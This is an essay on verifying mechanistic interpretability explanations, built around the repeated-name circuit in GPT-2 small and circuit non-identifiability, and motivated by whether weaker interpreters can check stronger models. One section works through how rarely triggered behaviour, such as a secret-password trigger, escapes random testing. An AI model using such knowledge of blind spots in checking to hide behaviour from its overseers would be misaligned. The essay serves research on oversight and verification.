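# Can explanations of neural networks be verified, and can a weaker interpreter check a stronger system?

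## What an explanation of a neural network claims

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that an automatic training procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network represents and computes. Its results are statements about the inside of a network, such as "this part of the network detects the repeated name". For any such statement, we can ask how to tell whether it is correct, and whether the checker can be less capable than the network. The target model is the network under study, and the interpreter is the person, program or model that produces or checks an explanation of it.

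The repeated-name statement comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this pattern. Wang and colleagues proposed that the network finds the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They assigned each of these steps to particular parts of the network, and named the parts that spot the repeat "duplicate token heads".

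### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay fixed for every input. The network processes each input through a series of layers, multiplying and adding numbers at each one. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while processing one input, so it changes with the input.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word of the text, and its parts read from these lists and add to them. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one word's list to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each of twelve layers. A duplicate token head uses information from the first "John" to add a signal about the repeat to the list for the second.

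Many neurons, the single numbers in an activation, often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are usually directions in the space of activations, or particular weighted sums of the numbers. Definitions of the word differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, requires a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect the behaviour connected with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace of the activations and leaves what that subspace means as an open empirical question. "We found a repeated-name feature" is therefore a strong claim under the first definition and a nearly empty one under the second.

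A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The circuit for repeated names has 26 attention heads in seven groups. It makes up 1.1% of the network's heads when each head is counted separately at each word position.

To find out whether a part matters, researchers change an internal value during a run and watch the output. They can copy in the value from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching, or they can knock the part out. Setting a head's output to zero may disrupt later parts that rely on its average value, so Wang and colleagues replaced the output with its average over sentences that have the same grammatical structure and contain three unrelated names. That average preserves information about the grammar but not about whether a name has occurred twice.

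A neural network still needs explaining even though anyone who has its weights can compute every activation exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that researchers have to study these networks by experiment, as biologists study cells, although the networks are mathematical functions that can be measured perfectly. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of description. For GPT-2 small, the computational level is the goal, naming the recipient of the drink. The algorithmic level is the procedure of finding the names and dropping the repeated one. The implementation level is the matrix multiplication. Someone who knows all the weights knows the implementation completely, but the weights don't include a description of the procedure, much as a full record of the voltages in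 a processor doesn't include a statement that the machine is sorting a list.

### Four kinds of claim

Not everything that an explanation method puts out is a claim. A saliency map is a picture that highlights the pixels to which a classifier's answer is most sensitive, and a picture is neither true nor false. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, count Páez, Krishnan and Buijsman among the critics, for whom such outputs are nothing like the propositions that make up a scientific explanation, and Räz, Baron, and Watson and Floridi among the more optimistic. Their own view is that the outputs can help people towards an explanation without usually being one, and that researchers should make them testable. Whoever is right about the word, somebody has to turn the picture into a sentence before anyone can check it. In the case of GPT-2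 small the sentence might be any of these:

- The information that "John" is a repeat is present in the activation at the second "John".
- The network uses that information when it ranks "Mary" above "John".
- The network runs a certain algorithm in a certain place: particular heads mark the repeat, others pass the mark on, and others again copy out the remaining name.
- On this one sentence, the signal from the duplicate token heads caused the answer "Mary".

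Researchers usually test whether a network's activations contain information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the information is there in some form. However, a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for nouns and verbs may be recognising individual words and getting the category as a by-product.

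Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires intervening on that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count black shapes in simple images until it made no mistakes. The network cuts each image into tiles and keeps an activation for every tile. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a single tile containing a shape, with over 90% accuracy. But when the researchers took such a tile's activation from an image with two shapes and inserted it into the run on an image with one, the answer stayed at one. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from these tiles, yet the same swap changed the answer from one to two. Because the count can also be read from other tiles in the last layers, which the swap leaves unchanged, the last-layer result shows only that the network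 does not use this copy of the count, which the probe alone could not have shown.

Language models show similar gaps. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer from a model's final layer for 73.9% of the questions the model had answered wrongly. Often, though, a model uses the information a probe finds to some degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations it reads into many candidate features. Some of these mattered both to the probe and, by a separate measure, to the model's answer. Removing 16 of them flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. In a matched test, removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features that mattered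 mainly to the probe therefore had a small effect on the model's answers, but the probe's weights alone did not reveal which features the model depended on.

A claim about an algorithm needs evidence that each step happens where the explanation places it, not just evidence that some part matters. Wang and colleagues tested the last step, copying, by feeding names to the three heads they held responsible for it. The input name was among the five most favoured outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Such a claim can be false because of details that don't affect the network's behaviour. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal the copying heads use to avoid a name consists mostly of that name's position, first or second in the opening clause. An explanation in which the network passes forward the name "John" itself would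 predict the same answers but get the mechanism largely wrong.

A claim about what caused a single output is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Joshi and colleagues use a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask whether it would have written "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the values it holds for the Colosseum. They argue that ordinary patching cannot fully answer this, because a counterfactual also requires a model of how the underlying variables depend on one another. That seems too strict for claims about the raw numbers, since the network is a deterministic function and a researcher can rerun the prompt with the other values in place and see the result. The requirement matters when the claim is about meaning, for instance that the model wrote "Paris" because layer five held the tower's location. A researcher cannot change that location directly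 and can only change numbers that may or may not represent it.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the copying heads in GPT-2 small, other heads that normally do not copy the name began copying it. To the extent that these backups succeed, the model still gives the same answer, even though the original heads produce it on an ordinary run. A test that checks only whether the output changes would miss the original heads' role.

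Published papers do not always reflect these differences in their wording. Joshi and colleagues had a language model grade 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers by comparing how strong the wording was with how much the method could support. About half of the claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. Typically, a paper reported the result of a patching experiment as "the circuit" that "performs" a task. Other language models repeated the grading with moderate agreement, and people checked only part of it. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, since much of the gap may be convention. For example, "the circuit" can just mean the one the researchers found.

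### Three meanings of "verified"

Someone who calls the repeated-name explanation verified may mean that it predicts the network's behaviour, describes the network's computation, or has been proved for all inputs.

As a prediction of behaviour it does very well. Its coverage, the share of what researchers observe that the explanation accounts for, is 99.3% on the sentences described above. But consider a different rule: output the name that is not the most recent one. In every sentence of this pattern the most recent name is also the repeated one, so the two rules give identical answers, and only one of them involves detecting a repeat. A sentence in which a third person, Anna, gives the drink would separate them, because the first rule leaves Anna in the running and the second excludes her. (An explanation that would have counted as a success whatever the network did is worse off still: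 it is unfalsifiable.)

Describing a network's computation is a higher standard than matching its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. In debates about verification, "faithful" on its own usually has the second meaning, that the explanation describes what the model actually computes. Wang and colleagues instead use it for outputs, and test whether the 26 heads in their circuit can do the task about as well as the whole network when everything else is knocked out. They also tested the circuit for missing and superfluous parts, and reported that it fails the most demanding versions of these tests. Such shortfalls are not unusual, since according to Barez and colleagues a circuit typically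 explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

Interpreting good scores on such tests still requires assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, observe that a score records what changed under an intervention, while the claim is that this change identifies a particular mechanism. One assumption behind patching is that it does not activate parallel components that were previously dormant, but backup heads in GPT-2 small do become active in this way under a knockout. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu chose by hand and read closely had a section setting out such assumptions.

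Proof is the strictest meaning of "verified". A proof covers every input in a stated set, while tests cover only a sample, here sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates. To be provable, the claim must also be true exactly as stated. GPT-2 small gets about 0.7% of the sentences wrong, so nobody can prove that it always prefers the name that occurs once. A provable claim would have to be weaker, such as a minimum accuracy over a fully specified set of sentences.

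### Producing an explanation and checking one

An interpreter can produce an explanation or check one. Producing one requires a search. Wang and colleagues started from the output of GPT-2 small, looked for the attention heads that affect it directly, then for the heads that affect those, and worked back to the duplicate token heads. To check an explanation, an interpreter starts with the finished explanation and tests whether it holds.

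Success at the first job is poor evidence of ability at the second, because a model trained on the literature can write a roughly correct explanation of GPT-2 small without examining it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, about the repeated-name circuit. The answer lists groups of heads, gives individual head numbers and describes the procedure step by step. It also credits the work to Anthropic, though the researchers were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

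A checker can skip the search. Anyone with the weights and the list of 26 heads can knock out the other attention heads and measure what remains. Other methods can also help. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a technique that breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. In one head of GPT-2 small, the technique found a component that writes the duplicate signal. This supports the explanation, but it is hardly an independent rediscovery, because the head was already known as a duplicate token head and the prompts contained many duplicated names.

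If checking an explanation is easier than finding one, a weaker interpreter might be able to check explanations of a target model that it could never have explained by itself. The hope of bridging a capability gap between the two depends largely on this. The repeated-name circuit gives some reason for caution. It did well on the easier tests and failed only the hardest ones, so its flaws would have been missed if nobody had thought of those tests, and devising them takes some of the same ingenuity as finding an explanation.

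## Why fitting every observation may confirm nothing

An easy test is one that a wrong explanation would probably pass too, and few tests are easier than a comparison with observations that the explainer already had. An explanation can therefore account for everything anyone has observed about a network and still have earned no extra belief. The argument runs as follows:

- An observation supports a hypothesis only if the observation would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false.
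- A sufficiently flexible explanation would have fitted the observations whatever the network computed.
- The fit of such an explanation, even a perfect fit, therefore gives little reason to believe it.

The conclusion concerns support rather than truth. A flexible explanation may happen to be correct, but then the fit is not what shows it.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the argument exact. In terms of odds:

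odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a correct explanation passes ÷ chance that a wrong one passes)

If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Suppose someone gives an explanation a 20% chance of being correct before any test, which means odds of 1 to 4. What a pass adds then depends on the test:

| Correct explanations pass | Wrong explanations pass | Ratio | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
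|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% | (no failure possible) |
| 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 20.5% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 83% | 1.3% |

The test in the bottom row is by far the most informative, although it sometimes rejects a correct explanation. A researcher who reports only that an explanation passed omits how often wrong explanations pass, which is the most important number.

Repeating a weak test may add no evidence, because an explanation that passed by being flexible will pass the next test for the same reason. Passing the 97% test 97 times is about as much evidence as passing the 5% test once only if a wrong explanation has an independent 3% chance of failing each time.

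The percentages are the weak point of this arithmetic. Nobody has a list of all the wrong explanations of a network, so the rate at which they pass is usually a judgement, although practical controls can replace part of that judgement with a measurement.

### Theories that always fit

The problem is much older than neural networks. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper realised that the theory could explain any case. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. Under the theory, both men feel inferior and need to prove that they dare to do what they did. Adler's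 admirers took this constant fit as the best argument for the theory, but Popper came to see it as a weakness.

Einstein's theory of gravitation ran a risk that Adler's did not. It implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced in photographs taken during an eclipse, and a clear absence of the shift would have refuted it. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift in 1919. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, and that a theory which no conceivable event could refute is not scientific. (He would not have accepted the table above, since he denied that evidence can make a theory even probable. One can keep his demand for risk without that part of his view.)

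Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made a similar complaint about research on neural networks. One of their two main examples is the saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods produced almost the same pictures after all the network's weights were reset to random values, and that a simple edge detector produced similar ones. People tend to notice edges anyway, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected anything in the network. In one experiment, saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers, and in another, the maps improved predictions only slightly.

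Morcos and Leavitt want researchers to state what result would count against an explanation. They demonstrate this by improving a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. Their first version is that selective neurons are "the foundation" of what a network does, which no result could contradict because nobody knows what it would mean for this to be false. The next version predicts that selective neurons exist. This could be tested, but finding a few would prove little, since some might turn up by chance. A better version predicts that removing selective neurons will reduce accuracy. The version they call strong predicts that removing curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. They also include a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads its information about curves over many neurons. If so, removing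 the corresponding direction in the space of activations should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Two studies could test the claim "this neuron matters" only because someone had turned it into a prediction about accuracy. Researchers had found a neuron in a text-predicting network that tracked whether a passage was positive or negative in tone. When Donnelly and Roegiest disabled it, the network could still judge the tone almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks under a penalty that discouraged neurons from responding selectively to one class of image, and found that the networks largely did without such neurons and sometimes performed better.

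### Rescuing an explanation after a failure

Even a failed prediction does not by itself refute an explanation. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, so a wrong prediction shows only that at least one of these is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended this to knowledge in general, and held that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

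A knockout test on an attention head in GPT-2 small assumes that the replacement value is neutral, that the sentences are typical, and that no other head compensates for the one removed. If the output barely changes, a researcher can give up either the claim that the head matters or one of these assumptions.

For the copying heads, Wang and colleagues gave up the last of these assumptions and appealed to backup heads. Popper called an assumption ad hoc if people introduce it to deal with a particular difficulty and cannot test it independently. Researchers can check separately that the backup heads start copying, so the claim about them is not ad hoc in this sense, whereas "the network must compensate somehow" would be.

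Appealing to compensation is still dangerous. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the amount of compensation varies from input to input. A researcher who can invoke it at will can attribute a large effect to the head's importance and a small effect to compensation, so no result counts against the head's importance.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging such cases by how a line of research develops over time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, he thought researchers always protect a core of claims by adjusting the assumptions around it. The research makes progress if each adjustment leads to a new and unexpected prediction and some of these predictions come true, but not if the adjustments only explain away the last failure.

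### Does it matter that the data came first?

Interpretability researchers usually look at a network's behaviour first and write the explanation afterwards. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts accommodation, and contrast it with prediction. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, uses "predictivist thesis" for the view that evidence known before a theory is proposed confirms it less strongly than evidence discovered later, and lists Leibniz, Huygens, Duhem and Popper among its supporters. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes thought that prediction only seems to add support because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some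 other reason for it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis in a way that the timing of a mere guess would not.

In Maher's best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all hundred outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now assert the same hundred outcomes on the same evidence, yet most people would trust the predictor about the last toss and not the reciter. The chance of calling 99 fair tosses correctly by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the predictor almost certainly has a method, while the reciter could get the first 99 right without one.

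*Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that the order in time does not matter in itself, apart from what it reveals about the method, and finds no scientifically significant role for it even in Maher's own account. Against this, *State of the field* describes a scientist who pretends to have predicted data that she had already gathered. Her lie seems to weaken her results, which would be hard to explain if accommodation were worth as much as prediction.

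Some philosophers go further and hold that a theory gets no support at all from facts that its author used to build it. Ronald Giere's reason was that such facts had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson answered with an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each back, and 600 are black. The hypothesis that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from these draws, and the draws support it very well, to within about three percentage points. (Bayes' rule seems to stumble here, because data that one already knows have a probability of 1 and cannot raise anything. Howson's way out is to work with the probability the data would have had for someone who did not yet know them.)

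Howson is right about the urn, but the draws only favour 60% over 30%. They do not show that the urn has one fixed proportion and that the draws are independent, because any sequence of black and white tickets gives some proportion. Researchers who fit an explanation to a network are often in the same position. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using one assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. A good fit is some evidence for this list over other lists, but much weaker evidence for the assumptions. The evidence for the assumptions is weaker still if the researcher can always improve the fit by lengthening the list or allowing more features per activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *Evaluating Explanations* that people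 tend to make these changes without clear justification.

In practice, it helps to ask whether the author used the evidence to build the explanation. Machine learning researchers already make a similar distinction when they hold out some data for testing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an explanation's accuracy to a score on training data. They compare its fruitfulness, meaning its success on observations the author did not have, to a score on held-out data, and they give the most credit when somebody has chosen those data to try to make the explanation fail.

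### Severe tests and three hard cases

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Applying this standard requires a judgement of how well the procedure catches errors, but no starting belief such as the 20% above. The same experiment can be a severe test of one claim and hardly a test of another. There are at least three ways an explanation can fit all the data without passing a severe test.

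If someone runs GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences, records its answers and offers the resulting lookup table as an explanation, the table will cover 100% of those cases. The same method would achieve full coverage for any other network. Like a record of past coin tosses, the table gives no reason to trust anything it implies about the next case. Its author could add a default answer for new sentences, but the first 10,000 would provide no evidence about whether that default is right.

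A full record of the network's arithmetic on each input is harder to dismiss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. One exists for every network, and unlike the table, it describes steps that occur in the network. They consider it accurate, precise and falsifiable, but not a good explanation. It is no shorter than the network, treats every input separately and yields no new predictions. They present simplicity and fruitfulness as signs that an explanation is true, but the record is completely true and has neither, so these virtues must at least partly measure usefulness.

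Suppose that a network does exactly what its explanation predicts, except when the input contains a rare trigger. A tester draws 10,000 inputs at random and sees no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the network departs from the explanation on fewer than about one in 3,300 inputs. At that rate, a network that handles a million inputs a day could still fail about 300 times daily. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it does not apply when someone who knows the trigger enters it deliberately.

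The severity of this test depends on how rare the trigger is. If the trigger appears in one input out of a thousand, 10,000 random samples would all miss it with a probability of about 0.005%, so a clean run almost rules it out. If it appears in one input out of a million, the samples would miss it 99% of the time, and a clean run would raise a 20% belief that the network has no such trigger to only 20.2%. If the trigger is a secret password of eight lower-case letters, random sampling is very unlikely to find it, because there are about 209 billion possible strings.

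An author can also make an explanation fit by including an "unexplained remainder". Suppose the explanation describes each activation as a sum of named features plus whatever is left over. The remainder is defined as the difference between the activation and the named part, so the sum is always correct, even if the names are nonsense. Explanations of real networks are rarely complete, and it is better to report a remainder than to hide it. But such an explanation can turn out to be false only if the author limits the remainder, for example by claiming that the named features account for at least 90% of the variation on new inputs.

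Even a small remainder may be important. A remainder of 1% of the variation could contain the network's whole response to a rare trigger, because the few inputs with the trigger hardly affect the average.

### Short explanations that cover a lot

These concerns apply to flexible explanations, and an author can reply that their explanation is not flexible. A one-sentence rule that accounts for thousands of answers cannot be adjusted separately for each one. Few short rules fit so many answers, so a wrong rule probably would not fit them, even if its author saw them all before writing it.

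Counting shows how strong this reply is. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so that there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers. Any fixed code has at most 2¹⁰⁰ rules that are exactly 100 bits (zeros and ones) long. If each rule settles all the answers, it fits only one pattern, so at most one pattern in 2⁹⁰⁰ has a rule of that length. Every pattern, however, has a lookup table that fits it, which takes 1,000 bits.

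Ayonrinde and Jaburi score this trade-off by taking the logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to the data and subtracting the explanation's length or some other measure of its complexity. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit improves the score. In the example above, measured in bits, guessing by coin toss scores −1,000, with nothing subtracted for length. The lookup table gets every answer right but is 1,000 bits long, so it also scores −1,000. A correct 100-bit rule scores −100. Adding an exception that takes ten bits to state improves the score only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. The penalty for complexity matters because conspiracy theories, for example, often account for odd facts that the official story leaves unexplained, but are more complex as a result.

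So wide coverage by a short explanation is real evidence, but mainly about behaviour. The counting compares the rule with random patterns, while the most plausible alternatives are other simple rules. For example, "Output the name that is not the most recent one" is about as short as the repeated-name rule and fits the same sentences. The fit makes it nearly certain that the answers of GPT-2 small follow some simple pattern, but it doesn't show which simple procedure the network carries out. The network may not use a simple procedure at all, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

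Length is also hard to measure. "This neuron detects deception" is short only because the reader supplies the meaning of "deception", and readers can stretch that meaning to suit each new case. The same claim might be very long if written as a program. Researchers could count the entities in an explanation, the bits needed to state it or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and *Evaluating Explanations* treats the choice among them as an open question. Brevity is also not enough by itself, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but doesn't help anyone understand it.

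When two short explanations fit equally well, researchers need an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. Hu and colleagues want interpretability researchers to plan for such experiments from the start. They recommend treating even the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis, and checking how much a result depends on how it was measured. Once researchers know that a part matters, they should state which operation it performs and derive what should and should not change when they disturb it. This advice helps researchers choose experiments, but it does not give the rate at which wrong explanations would survive them.

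Their best example comes from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. Recordings of this activity would fit any of three explanations. Each side might sustain the activity by itself, the two sides might hold spare copies, or each might depend on the other. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. So either side can hold the plan alone and restore it in the other.

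## When many incompatible explanations fit one network

Li and colleagues could settle the question about the mouse because they were choosing among three explanations that predicted different results. With a neural network, researchers usually don't know how many explanations remain possible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks so small that a computer could try nearly every possibility.

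The term "identifiable" is borrowed from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of validity. If two incompatible explanations meet the standard, meeting it is no reason to prefer either. Two explanations are incompatible here if they cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

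### Three standards for a circuit

Wang and colleagues judged their repeated-name circuit by three standards, which later papers mostly use or adapt. The standards rely on a score F, which measures how strongly the network's output favors the right name over the wrong one, averaged over many sentences.

- Faithfulness, which for them concerns outputs only: the circuit alone gets nearly the same F as the whole network.
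- Completeness: the circuit and the network respond alike to damage. If C is the circuit, M the network and K any set of the circuit's parts, then the difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) is small.
- Minimality: every part of the circuit earns its place. For each part there is some set K of other parts such that, once K is gone, removing this part too changes F noticeably.

A circuit is "complete", in the technical sense used here, if it still behaves like the network when the same parts are removed from both. Suppose a network can find the right name by either of two routes, A and B, and each works well enough alone. A circuit that contains only A reproduces every answer, so its coverage is full. But it is incomplete, because when a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has nothing left, while the network still answers through B. A circuit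 containing both routes passes this test. It is also minimal, because removing either route makes a difference once the other is gone.

Completeness therefore rules out some rival explanations that meet the faithfulness criterion, but it is hard to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues could check only some of them. The circuit failed the completeness test when they searched for the subsets most likely to violate it.

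### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

XOR is a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute it. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

One way was to start from the network. The researchers listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, ran each with the rest deleted, and kept those that always gave the right answer. There were 85 of these perfect circuits. For each one, they worked layer by layer, trying to read every neuron as a logic gate. They looked for a cut-off that splits the neuron's activations into low (0) and high (1), and then for a gate that would produce the same split of the inputs. If several readings worked, they followed up each one. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about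 45,500 altogether.

The other method started from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates, and searched the network for neurons that could act as those gates. An assignment of gates to neurons counted as perfect if swapping the neurons' values between two inputs always produced the output the algorithm would give after the same swap. The search found perfect assignments for both algorithms, 159 in total.

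A neuron can be interpreted as two different gates if its activation has more than two levels. In another network of the same shape, one neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. If activations above −0.003 count as 1, this neuron computes NAND ("not both"). If the cut-off is 0.321, it computes NOR ("neither"). A second neuron orders the inputs the same way. XOR is true when NAND is true and NOR is false, so the circuit needs one neuron for each gate, and either neuron can be assigned either gate. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of this circuit, twelve for each assignment.

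As the two middle layers widened from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The larger figures are undercounts because the search skipped circuits that include most of the network.

Training on more tasks, by contrast, reduces the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three to compute up to six different gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and showed no clear change after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity. Adding noise to the inputs during training almost halved the number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but more than doubled the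 total number of interpretations.

Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect should be stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues found one sign that the problem can persist in a larger network. They trained a network with 784 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Since any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to any of these, the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

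### Rivals that are one explanation written twice

The counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues tested circuits only for faithfulness, so in a network with two routes, A and B, they would count A alone, B alone and both together as three separate circuits. The completeness test would reject the first two.

Some interpretations also differ only in wording. Many of the 24 interpretations share all their cut-offs, so they give every neuron the same value on every input. They may differ, for example, in whether a neuron in the second layer computes "NAND or NOR" or copies NAND. These gates would give different results only if NAND were false and NOR true, which no input can cause. Grouping the 24 interpretations by their cut-offs leaves six. That is still too many, and some of the six disagree about which neuron computes NAND.

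Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a general way to merge such duplicates, which is to call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. On ordinary inputs, interpretations with the same cut-offs are equivalent, because any network whose neurons take those values fits them all. Whether the two NAND assignments are equivalent depends on how freely a researcher may choose which neuron plays which role.

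Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use an indirect test. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is near 0 if the variants are always closer and near 1 if the variants and the other network can't be told apart.

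They tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the numbers and two look for duplicates by counting. The sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and 0.01 when compared with the counting programs. On the repeated-name task, they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in each.

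This is a promising way to tell whether two networks work alike, but it doesn't show which of several rival explanations of one network is right. For GPT-2 and Pythia, it also relied on published circuits to identify which parts were safe to alter. If those circuits are not unique, the choice of variants is partly arbitrary too.

### Different circuits with the same performance

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for rival circuits in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. In the copying task they used, a model should continue a text of the form "A B C D … A B C" with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control condition. The task was the same throughout, so a circuit for rare words should in principle look like a circuit for common ones.

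They found the circuits with an automatic pruning method. For each connection in turn, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted text without the repetition. If the output hardly changes, the method permanently deletes the connection. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed widely, even when the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same band. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs. But each circuit worked about as well on the data from the other runs as on its own. Connections that the method selected for only one band gave the other bands 81 to 97% of the benefit they gave that band. In all but the smallest model, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered 99% of a full circuit's performance.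 Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that nobody should treat a single result as *the* mechanism.

Such tests might be unable to detect a real difference. To rule this out, the researchers trained small transformers on a task in which a cue tells the model either to copy an answer from the text or to recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, knocking out different parts damaged one skill and spared the other, so the models clearly used different routes for the two skills. The method detected this difference. Circuits for different skills shared 21% of their combined connections, compared with 79% for repeated runs on one skill, and the connections specific to one skill did not help with the other.

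The competing circuits in Pythia seem to share essential parts and differ in parts that can substitute for one another. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and nearly to zero in the rest. If the circuits were independent, the remaining ones would have kept the model accurate. The experiments don't show whether the model itself has several ways of doing the task or the pruning method makes arbitrary choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that finding out would require targeted removal of several circuits.

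### What two analysts would report

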